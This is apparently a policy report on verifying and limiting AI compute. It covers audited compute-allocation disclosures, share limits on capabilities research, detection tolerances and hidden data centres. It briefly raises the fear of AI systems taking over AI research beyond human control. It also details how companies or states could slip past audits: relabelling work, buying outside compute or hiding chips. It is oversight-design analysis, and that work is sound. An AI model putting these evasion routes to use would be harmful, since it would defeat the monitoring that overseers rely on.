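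*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international institutions, gives the example of a 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside a nuclear power station and argues that outsiders could detect and monitor both. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, while uranium mines and nuclear facilities are spread across many countries. This concentration, which Baker lists as a major difference between the two cases, should make an initial count of chips easier if the manufacturers cooperate.

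Small shipments are harder to trace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border officials can detect radioactive material but have no equivalent way to detect chips. It also compares splitting a training run among several providers to splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting threshold.

One method used to inspect Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement would suit AI chips well. Iran had to get approval through a UN channel before importing a wide range of nuclear-related equipment, and inspectors monitored the places where it made and stored centrifuges. According to Baker, the import channel was the agreement's only new kind of monitoring. A similar channel for AI chips could record each purchase and compare it with the buyer's declared inventory. It would work best while most countries still have to import their chips.

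### How much does proportion prove?

The Iranian case gives little support for relying on a proportionality test alone. A plant sized to fuel one large reactor can enrich enough uranium for more than 20 bombs a year, so the more nuclear power a country has, the less protection the test provides. A similar problem arises with AI, because a company that needs many chips to serve its customers can also use them for a large training run.

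International rules do not generally require countries to justify their enrichment capacity, and the World Nuclear Association reports that the world had a significant surplus in recent years. Iran complained that the demand to remove centrifuges went beyond the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most members from acquiring nuclear weapons but does not limit enrichment based on need. The six powers negotiated a limit with Iran because they distrusted it. Wood and colleagues warn that many states have tired of giving up rights while others keep nuclear weapons. A need test that applied to only some countries' AI chips would probably face the same objection.

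Shavit credits nuclear verification with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 use nuclear power. This success came mainly from inspecting material and facilities. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems that states have widely adopted. An earlier system focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. States then gave inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activity. A check that only compares declared chips with declared needs would likewise miss undeclared chips.

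Baker concludes that states could reduce the problems of verifying AI training to ones they have managed before, if they first develop secure ways to inspect chips and set up a limited system they can expand. He acknowledges that nuclear inspectors never had to verify what software was running, and that states may accept less intrusion for AI because its risks seem more speculative. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation researcher cited in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is more critical of nuclear governance as a model. He argues that it developed over decades in response to crises and became a patchwork instead of a coherent standard.

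Events since Baker's study make one of his arguments less convincing. He expected states to agree to disclose the locations of their data centres, because nearly all had done so for their nuclear energy facilities. But Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. A government that fears an attack on its data centres might now be more reluctant to declare them, even if it has no more chips than it needs.

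## Would limits on the division of compute work better than a test of need?

A regulator could limit the share of a company's AI chips used to develop more capable AI without limiting how many chips the company owns. The company would have to report how it divides its compute, but not prove that it needs the total. The regulator could then do without a demand forecast like the one Iran gave for its reactors.

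Supporters of such limits want to slow AI development. They call this pacing, which Lifland defines as delaying the development of AI systems of a given capability. They worry especially about AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up beyond human control. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading US developers signed an open letter in 2026 asking the government to support work on pacing tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support.

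In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, which makes models more capable. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause in development, because any chips that customers did not use would have to stand idle.

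### From logs to a public report

Larsen and Dean describe in more detail how a company could produce a verified compute allocation disclosure, the audited report that Lifland proposed:

1. The company logs everything its chips do, in chip-hours. Each entry gives the user, chip type and time. For a research job, the entry also lists the code and datasets, and any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. For customer or internal inference, it gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
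2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI systems and human reviewers sort the workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that do not.
4. The company estimates its idle compute, including spares, downtime and new machines that it has not started using.
5. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios, unresolved discrepancies and estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities research.
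6. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these reports where a false statement has legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then moving to financial reports or a direct legal requirement. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves.

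The conversion ratios can change the result. Suppose a company serves customers on 60,000 H100s and does research on 20,000 newer chips. Research takes 40% of the compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 50% if each counts as three. Both ratios may be defensible, because a chip can be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another. A regulator would therefore have to choose the ratios before setting a limit.

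If capabilities projects accounted for 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research, a random sample of 30 projects would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If they accounted for 2%, the chance would be about 45%. But readers might not recognise a capabilities project from the company's own description, so the auditor would also need to see the code and data.

### What the shares would mean

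Larsen and Dean give two example disclosures, one without a limit on capabilities research and one with a limit. The figures are illustrations, not measurements of any company:

| Use | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, including safety research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The 66% apparently combines the 64% for research mentioned earlier with another 2% for serving customers whose conversations the company later uses in training.

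Lowering research's share of compute from 66% to 20% would cut research compute by a factor of 3.3 if total compute stayed the same. But a company that keeps buying chips can expand its research without raising that share. If its total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, its research compute would return to the original level in about 10 months. A regulator that wanted a lasting reduction would have to keep lowering the permitted share or also limit total compute.

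How strict the limit is also depends on the period over which the regulator averages the share. Consider a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents that wants to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. If it could never use more than 20% of its chips for capabilities research, the run would take about 165 days. If the limit applied to a yearly average, the company could put its whole fleet on the run and finish in 33 days, using only 9% of the year's chip-hours. With a two-week average, it could use the whole fleet for less than three days in each two-week period.

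A limit on the division of compute must also specify whether idle chips count toward the total. If a company uses 20% of its chips for capabilities research and leaves 30% idle, that research accounts for 29% of the compute in use.

### How large could the errors be?

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even with that incentive. Nobody has yet set up such a system, so a regulator should not treat this estimate as a measured error rate.

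If the estimate means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, almost a third more. A limit intended to cut research from 66% to 20% would still achieve most of that reduction. But in a fleet of 500,000 H100-equivalents, 6% is 30,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 110 days at 35% utilisation. An audit with that error could support a limit on overall research but could not rule out a single forbidden run.

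For rules within the United States, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough. For agreements between countries, it would want hardware such as network taps, because a government has more ways to tamper with the evidence than a company does. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says such technical tools are not ready to deploy.

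### Do other limits need the same records?

Lifland argues that verified allocation is necessary for nearly every limit on AI development short of switching the chips off. A company could break almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on chips that auditors do not effectively monitor. Auditors therefore have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company is not using chips they cannot see.

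One of his examples is a rule that a company must wait before using a new model internally. The auditors would have to confirm that no internal job was running the model, which means distinguishing internal jobs from customers' jobs. They would also have to check that no customer was using the model for research and passing the results back to the company. A rule requiring approval before large training runs would fail if the company had chips outside the auditors' view.

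He rates his confidence in these arguments as "Medium" and says he would not be surprised to have missed important considerations. His case is strongest for accounting for all the chips and weaker for classifying every workload by purpose, at least if the rule only covers large training runs. The earlier compute accounting example showed that an inspector can sometimes rule out a large hidden run without knowing what the missing jobs were.

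Lifland argues that delaying training runs is not enough. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and a company could apply all those improvements at once when it was allowed to train again. Other countries might also steal them in the meantime. To slow this research, a regulator would have to limit experiments as well as large runs, and auditors would have to distinguish experiments from other work. How much auditors have to classify therefore depends on whether the regulator wants to slow research or only prevent large runs.

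### Difficult cases

Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. They acknowledge that they cannot define this precisely and that many cases are borderline.

Answering a customer normally counts as external inference. If the company later trains on the conversation, or on a paraphrase of it, Larsen and Dean would count the compute used to answer as capabilities compute. A company that decided in September to train on conversations from March would therefore have to correct figures it had already published. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would avoid this by having companies agree not to train on customer data, but they would lose a source of training material. Some customers' contracts also prevent the developer from keeping transcripts, so auditors could not read those conversations to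 check the label.

An internal coding agent might repair a company's billing system and later improve its training code. Larsen and Dean classify both jobs as internal inference but count only the work on training code towards capabilities. The log lets an auditor trace which agent started which research job. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, auditors would have to classify a very large number of small jobs and would probably need help from AI systems.

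**Rollouts** are the attempts at a task that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Generating them is inference and can take most of the compute, as in the earlier example with ten answers. Larsen and Dean count rollouts as capabilities compute when they help train a more capable model.

A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could make the model both safer and more useful. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the whole project would count towards the limit on capabilities research. That rule makes it harder for a company to relabel capabilities work as safety work, but a company near its limit might cut useful safety research.

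The AI Futures Project's August proposal relies on publication instead. A company could count research towards its safety minimum if it published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. If it did capabilities research under that label, it alone would fund work that its competitors could also use. But it might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group suggests starting with a 5% minimum, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and later raising it to perhaps 25%.

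**Outside compute.** A developer could pay another company to generate training data. The seller would correctly report this work as serving a customer, and it would not appear among the jobs on the buyer's own chips. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies state explicitly in their reports that they are not using outside compute this way. The AI Futures Project proposes that they agree not to buy any AI-generated data. To check either promise, auditors would need to compare the buyer's purchases with the sellers' records.

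### Preparing for a conditional limit

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes reallocating compute only if automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, developing applications, or making further automation safer. This might let people benefit from existing AI sooner while slowing the development of more powerful systems.

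Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that this strategy will be impossible without preparation now. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger never appears. The measures should be cheap, target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. They should also avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

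A trial of the logs and audits would fit these criteria better than an immediate limit. It would cost much less than moving half a company's compute, and a regulator would learn how often auditors disagree about classifications before any penalty depended on those classifications. But Fist and colleagues would keep much of the disclosure about automated AI research voluntary and focus legal mandates on risk management, so they might think a law requiring companies to publish their compute shares goes too far.

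### Cost, secrecy and competition

A limit on capabilities research would slow US developers, and one objection is that Chinese developers would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from US models and methods. It argues that limits on US compute would use up part of the US lead but probably not all. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so US companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than one might expect.

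That argument also weakens the case for a share limit. If a company would fall only slightly behind after losing more than two-thirds of its research compute, the limit would not delay it much. The AI Futures Project also notes that a constant share limit would cause most of its delay while AI systems were still relatively weak. The group thinks a slowdown would be more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and could also help with safety research.

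Companies may object that the reports would reveal business secrets. The shares would show competitors how much a company was investing in its next model, and the project descriptions might reveal more. Fist and colleagues consider such concerns manageable for most information about automated AI research, partly because leading companies already understand the industry's general technical trends. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have so far not given the evaluators inside their companies the full employee-like access they were promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. Compute auditors might need even wider access, since a job's purpose may be clear only from its code.

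If companies agreed on a limit among themselves, they could also break competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a US court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal exemptions give only partial protection. A limit set by Congress would not need a private agreement, but it could still favour large companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would burden new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. Applying the same percentage to every company would also favour large ones. With a 20% limit, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for capabilities research, while one with 50,000 could use only 10,000. Exempting smaller companies would reduce this problem.

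The US government may not yet have the authority to set a limit. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposal points out that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. Congress could pass such a statute, but the president opposes binding AI rules and can veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that to be hard at today's level of concern.

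### What companies have offered

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he did not endorse a limit on compute shares. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI later announced that it would also allow them in some form.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with an outline for legislation. It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit them for testing and auditing, and admit evaluators. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, though safety work would be exempt.

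Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on compute but does not propose specific thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. According to thezvi, OpenAI has suggested another measure of progress, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it tracks the results of research rather than the compute used.

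Anthropic has adopted two measures as experiments. It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Neither limits how the company divides its compute.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) supports a waiting period but prefers limits on research compute. His group's model projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. It projects that the six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue during the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That paper also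 uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result is not independent support for Lifland's.

Outsiders cannot easily check either of Anthropic's measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pre-training, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work during the 14 days. To verify the waiting period, an evaluator would have to know which model each internal job used and whether the job advanced capabilities. Larsen and Dean's log would contain much of this information, so Amodei's proposal would require classifying jobs in some of the same ways as a share limit would.

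### What each test controls

A test of need limits how many chips a company has, while a share limit restricts what it does with them:

| | Test of need | Share limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Its capacity fits present or forecast demand | Its capabilities research stays within a set share |
| What inspectors must verify | Chips, tokens, throughput and the basis of the forecast | Chips, and the purpose of each workload |
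| What remains free | How the company uses its approved chips | How many chips it owns |
| What happens if it stops complying | It can misuse only the approved chips | It can misuse its whole fleet |

The translation company would pass a 20% limit on training's share of chip-hours, because training took only 5%. It could keep all 10,000 chips without explaining why 80% of their time went unused. If it obeyed the limit, it could train on 2,000 chips and would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could do so in 29 days if it broke the limit and used every chip. A test of need would have left it with 3,000 chips, which would need at least 96 days, but would not have restricted how much it trained on them.

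A share limit therefore seems the better way to slow research at large developers in a country that can audit and punish them. It directly restricts the development work that takes up most of their compute, and the regulator does not have to predict how many customers they will have. Classification errors would be a serious problem, but auditors could at least examine work that had already happened.

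A share limit is much less useful against a state that might expel the auditors and keep all its chips, or for an exporter assessing a new buyer whose chips have not run anything yet. A test of need would suit those cases better.

A regulator could also use the logs to improve a test of need. The staged test described earlier compares forecasts with verified customer use, which Larsen and Dean's method would record separately from research. The regulator could therefore require the logs first and decide later whether to limit how compute is divided, the total amount, or both.

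## What should follow when the figures do not match?

Suppose the translation company has 4,200 chips switched on and declares that its service occupies 2,900 of them at its daily peak. Inspectors use its token logs and a throughput test to calculate that the service needs only 2,300. The gap of 600 chips could have four explanations:

| Explanation | How it could produce the gap | Evidence that would support it |
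|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The inspectors tested shorter conversations than customers have at busy hours | A new test with requests from the busiest hours closes the gap |
| Failed forecast | The company reserved 600 chips for customers who never came | The chips were idle, and dated plans and orders match the forecast |
| Disputed classification | The company counted text it generated for training its next model as part of the service | Both sides agree on which jobs ran but not on what to call them |
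| Concealment | The chips did work that the company omitted or misdescribed | The chips were busy, and the records are missing or repeatedly fail a rerun |

The inspectors should first find out whether the 600 chips were busy, which power readings can show with little effort. If the chips were idle, the company probably overestimated its demand or exaggerated it. If they were busy, the inspectors need to open the records of what the chips ran. If a rerun fails once, the cause could be a technical fault, so the inspectors would repeat it before drawing a conclusion.

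Inspectors can also look at the direction of the errors, since honest random errors should sometimes make an operator look better and sometimes worse. If both are equally likely, the chance that twelve monthly errors in a row all favour the operator is about 1 in 4,000. But a badly calibrated meter could produce the same pattern, so inspectors should test the meter before they suspect the operator.

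*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how an inspector's mistake can look like cheating. Kimpson measured the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 and trained a detector on recordings of permitted work to flag anything that looked different. When the recordings left out idle time, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, even though the idle time had been declared. With another faulty set of recordings, the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test and raised no alarm on the declared work.

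Inspectors also need to check their equipment when the figures match. Kimpson suggests testing the detector on work known to be training. A working version of the detector flagged all of this work, and a faulty version flagged 0.17%.

### Setting the tolerance

Some gap will always remain, so a regulator has to decide how large a gap to accept. A percentage is a poor way to set this limit. If 10% of a fleet of one million H100-equivalents is unaccounted for, those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 165 days at 35% utilisation, by the conversion-time formula. In a cluster of 20,000 chips, 10% is only 2,000 chips, which would need more than 22 years for the same run.

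The regulator could instead start from the training run it must detect and work backwards:

tolerated chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

The table gives the number of chips that could complete each run in one year at 35% utilisation. The tolerance has to be below that number.

| Run to rule out | Unaccounted chips | Share of a fleet of 1 million | Share of a fleet of 20,000 |
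|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 91 | 0.009% | 0.5% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 910 | 0.09% | 4.5% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9,100 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 45,000 | 4.5% | More than the fleet |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 91,000 | 9.1% | More than the fleet |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which would prohibit training above limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

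The choice of threshold largely determines whether compute accounting is good enough. Larsen and Dean's estimated error of 6% would be 60,000 chips in the fleet of one million. With an error that size, inspectors could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, but not one of 5 × 10²⁶. To enforce the draft treaty's limit on the same fleet, they would have to account for all but about 90 chips, which none of the methods described so far comes close to doing.

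A cautious regulator would assume that a hidden run could be more efficient. At 60% utilisation, every tolerance in the table falls by about two-fifths. As with spare capacity, the regulator should set one tolerance for all operators whose chips could work together.

### False alarms

With complete recordings, Kimpson's detector found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. One alarm on one chip is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but even a rate one-hundredth as high would produce about 2,700 a day.

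Inspectors could not investigate every alarm. They could look for thousands of chips raising alarms at once, since a large training run uses many chips together for weeks. An ordinary software update might also cause this, but inspectors could recognise it if the operator had announced the update beforehand.

False alarms are a problem even for a much more selective test, because violations are likely to be rare. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres, two of them hide a forbidden run, and a yearly check flags 95% of violators and 2% of honest sites. On average, the check flags about 20 honest sites and 2 violators, so a flagged site has only about a 9% chance of being a violator.

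A second check with the same accuracy would clear nearly all of the 20 honest sites, and a site that failed both checks would have about an 82% chance of being a violator. But this holds only if the two checks make independent errors. If an honest site failed the first check because it repeated calculations to save memory, a second check that also didn't account for those repeats would fail it again.

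### Looking for undeclared capacity

A data centre's accounts can balance even if its owner has other chips elsewhere. Investigators can start with chip supply records, because few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, however. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

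In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that customs officials look for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need. This applies a proportionality test to a region instead of a company. Banks could also report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

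Power data have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could examine every site in the first group but would struggle with the second. More efficient chips will also make power a weaker signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing capacity would need about 32 megawatts in three years.

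These limits are based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 months, and 100,000 could do it in about 33 days. Investigators might therefore miss a site large enough to break most of the proposed limits.

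People who work at a hidden site, or supply it, may be the best source of evidence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for information that led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 over the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. A government hiding a data centre could stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with employees.

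Intelligence agencies can combine all these sources, but they may be unwilling to show their evidence to other countries. An inspection can turn a secret suspicion into a finding that others can check. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to decide where to send its inspectors.

### The dispute over secrecy

Each of these steps gives the inspecting side more information, some of it unrelated to compliance. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on military and foreign affairs, argues that this exposure could prevent an agreement. Inspectors checking a limit on training runs might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its research. AI systems that find violations can also extract secrets from compliance records, so better analysis makes the problem worse. A government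 must also consider what a rival could infer from stored records years later.

The article's main example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about other matters and never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

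In the example of 1,000 data centres, if inspectors chose among the 22 flagged sites at random, three inspections would have about a 26% chance of reaching at least one of the two violators, and seven would have about a 55% chance. A second remote check would leave only two or three sites on the list, so three inspections would usually be enough. Better remote checks can therefore reduce the number of intrusive visits, provided the checks reveal less than the visits would.

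Supporters of confidential checking think it can reduce the trade-off. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that software check secret records in a data centre both states have verified, much as in Cankaya's sealed auditing facility. They assume that sensitive military and intelligence work would also have to be checked. Even so, they judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not today.

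In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo calls a similar approach "structured transparency". The two sides would agree on a few claims to check, and the operator would keep its models and data secret. Amodo builds tools for such checks, so it has an interest in their success. It is working on a pilot with a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures.

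The War on the Rocks article accepts that checks should separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and adds that the inspected side must be able to verify what left the building. But it says that whether this can work against a hostile state is conjecture. This doubt seems strongest for a test of need. Confidential checking can hide what each chip was doing, but the other side needs to know a country's total computing capacity to judge whether it is proportionate, and that total may itself be a secret. The facility could report only whether the total was within the permitted margin, but the other side would then have to trust the calculation of need, which depends on forecasts.

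AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states need not wait for new technology. Inspectors could work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. This might work well within one country, but between rival states it would give inspectors the kind of access that worries governments most.

### A graduated response

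Researchers have written much less about what to do after a mismatch than about how to find one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis, and Wasil and colleagues list proportionate enforcement as a subject for future work. A regime could respond in five steps, moving to the next only if the mismatch remained:

1. Clarification: the operator explains the gap and supplies any missing records by a fixed date.
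2. Wider sampling: inspectors open more records, rerun more jobs and test their own instruments.
3. Challenge inspection: inspectors visit a site of their choice at short notice, including one that nobody has declared.
4. Suspension of new capacity: the operator may not receive or switch on more chips until it has explained the gap.
5. Penalties: the authority fines the operator, restricts its existing chips or prosecutes those responsible.

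Most honest mismatches should end at the first two steps. If the inspectors made an error, they should correct it. If a forecast was wrong, the regulator can approve less capacity at the next stage without punishing the company, since companies that feared a penalty might order too little and leave customers waiting. If the dispute is over a classification, the regulator should rule on the label and apply the ruling from then on. Only concealment or repeated refusal to supply records would justify the last step.

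The steps also have to be completed before a violation could be. In the earlier example, 100,000 unaccounted chips could finish a large run in 165 days. If the operator reported every 90 days, had 30 days to explain a gap and then faced 45 days of sampling and inspection, the run could be complete before anyone intervened. Monthly reports and a two-week deadline would leave much more time. If a run could still finish before the procedure does, the regulator could suspend new capacity while it investigates. That would stop the gap from growing, but the operator could keep using the chips already unaccounted for, so a serious case might require switching some of them off temporarily.

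### At home and between rivals

A domestic regulator could take all five steps if the law gave it the power. The United States and China could take most of them against each other only by agreement:

| Step | Domestic regulator | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Demands records and fines companies for false answers | Asks through diplomatic channels |
| Wider sampling | Orders the operator to open more records | Needs the other government's consent |
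| Challenge inspection | Enters the site, with a court order where necessary | Needs consent, which the other side can withdraw |
| Suspension of new capacity | Withholds permits or stops deliveries | Refuses exports but cannot stop domestic production |
| Penalties | Fines, prosecution or closure | Sanctions, publicity or leaving the agreement |

Each government could make its own companies comply and share the results with the other. China already requires AI models to be registered and tested, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In the hypothetical agreement described in the War on the Rocks article, national law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. The two states would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. This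 could work against a company that broke the rules, but would be much weaker if the company's own government had ordered the violation.

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In late September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders met again, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked how the text would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

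Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment does not require either side to declare chips or admit inspectors. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Xi also called for more coordination on AI security risks, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

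Experts disagree about whether the dialogue should aim for more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could set up a way to manage crises instead. McGuire has also said that September's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

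Export controls give the United States some power to suspend new capacity in China, but it has already used much of that power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips. If China needs fewer American chips, a threat to withhold them will be less effective.

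Triolo told VOA that both governments would need to require their own companies to report serious AI incidents before they could notify each other. A compute agreement would also depend on domestic reporting, because neither government could give the other a complete inventory of its companies' chips without first collecting one. The United States dropped its reporting rule for large clusters in January 2025.
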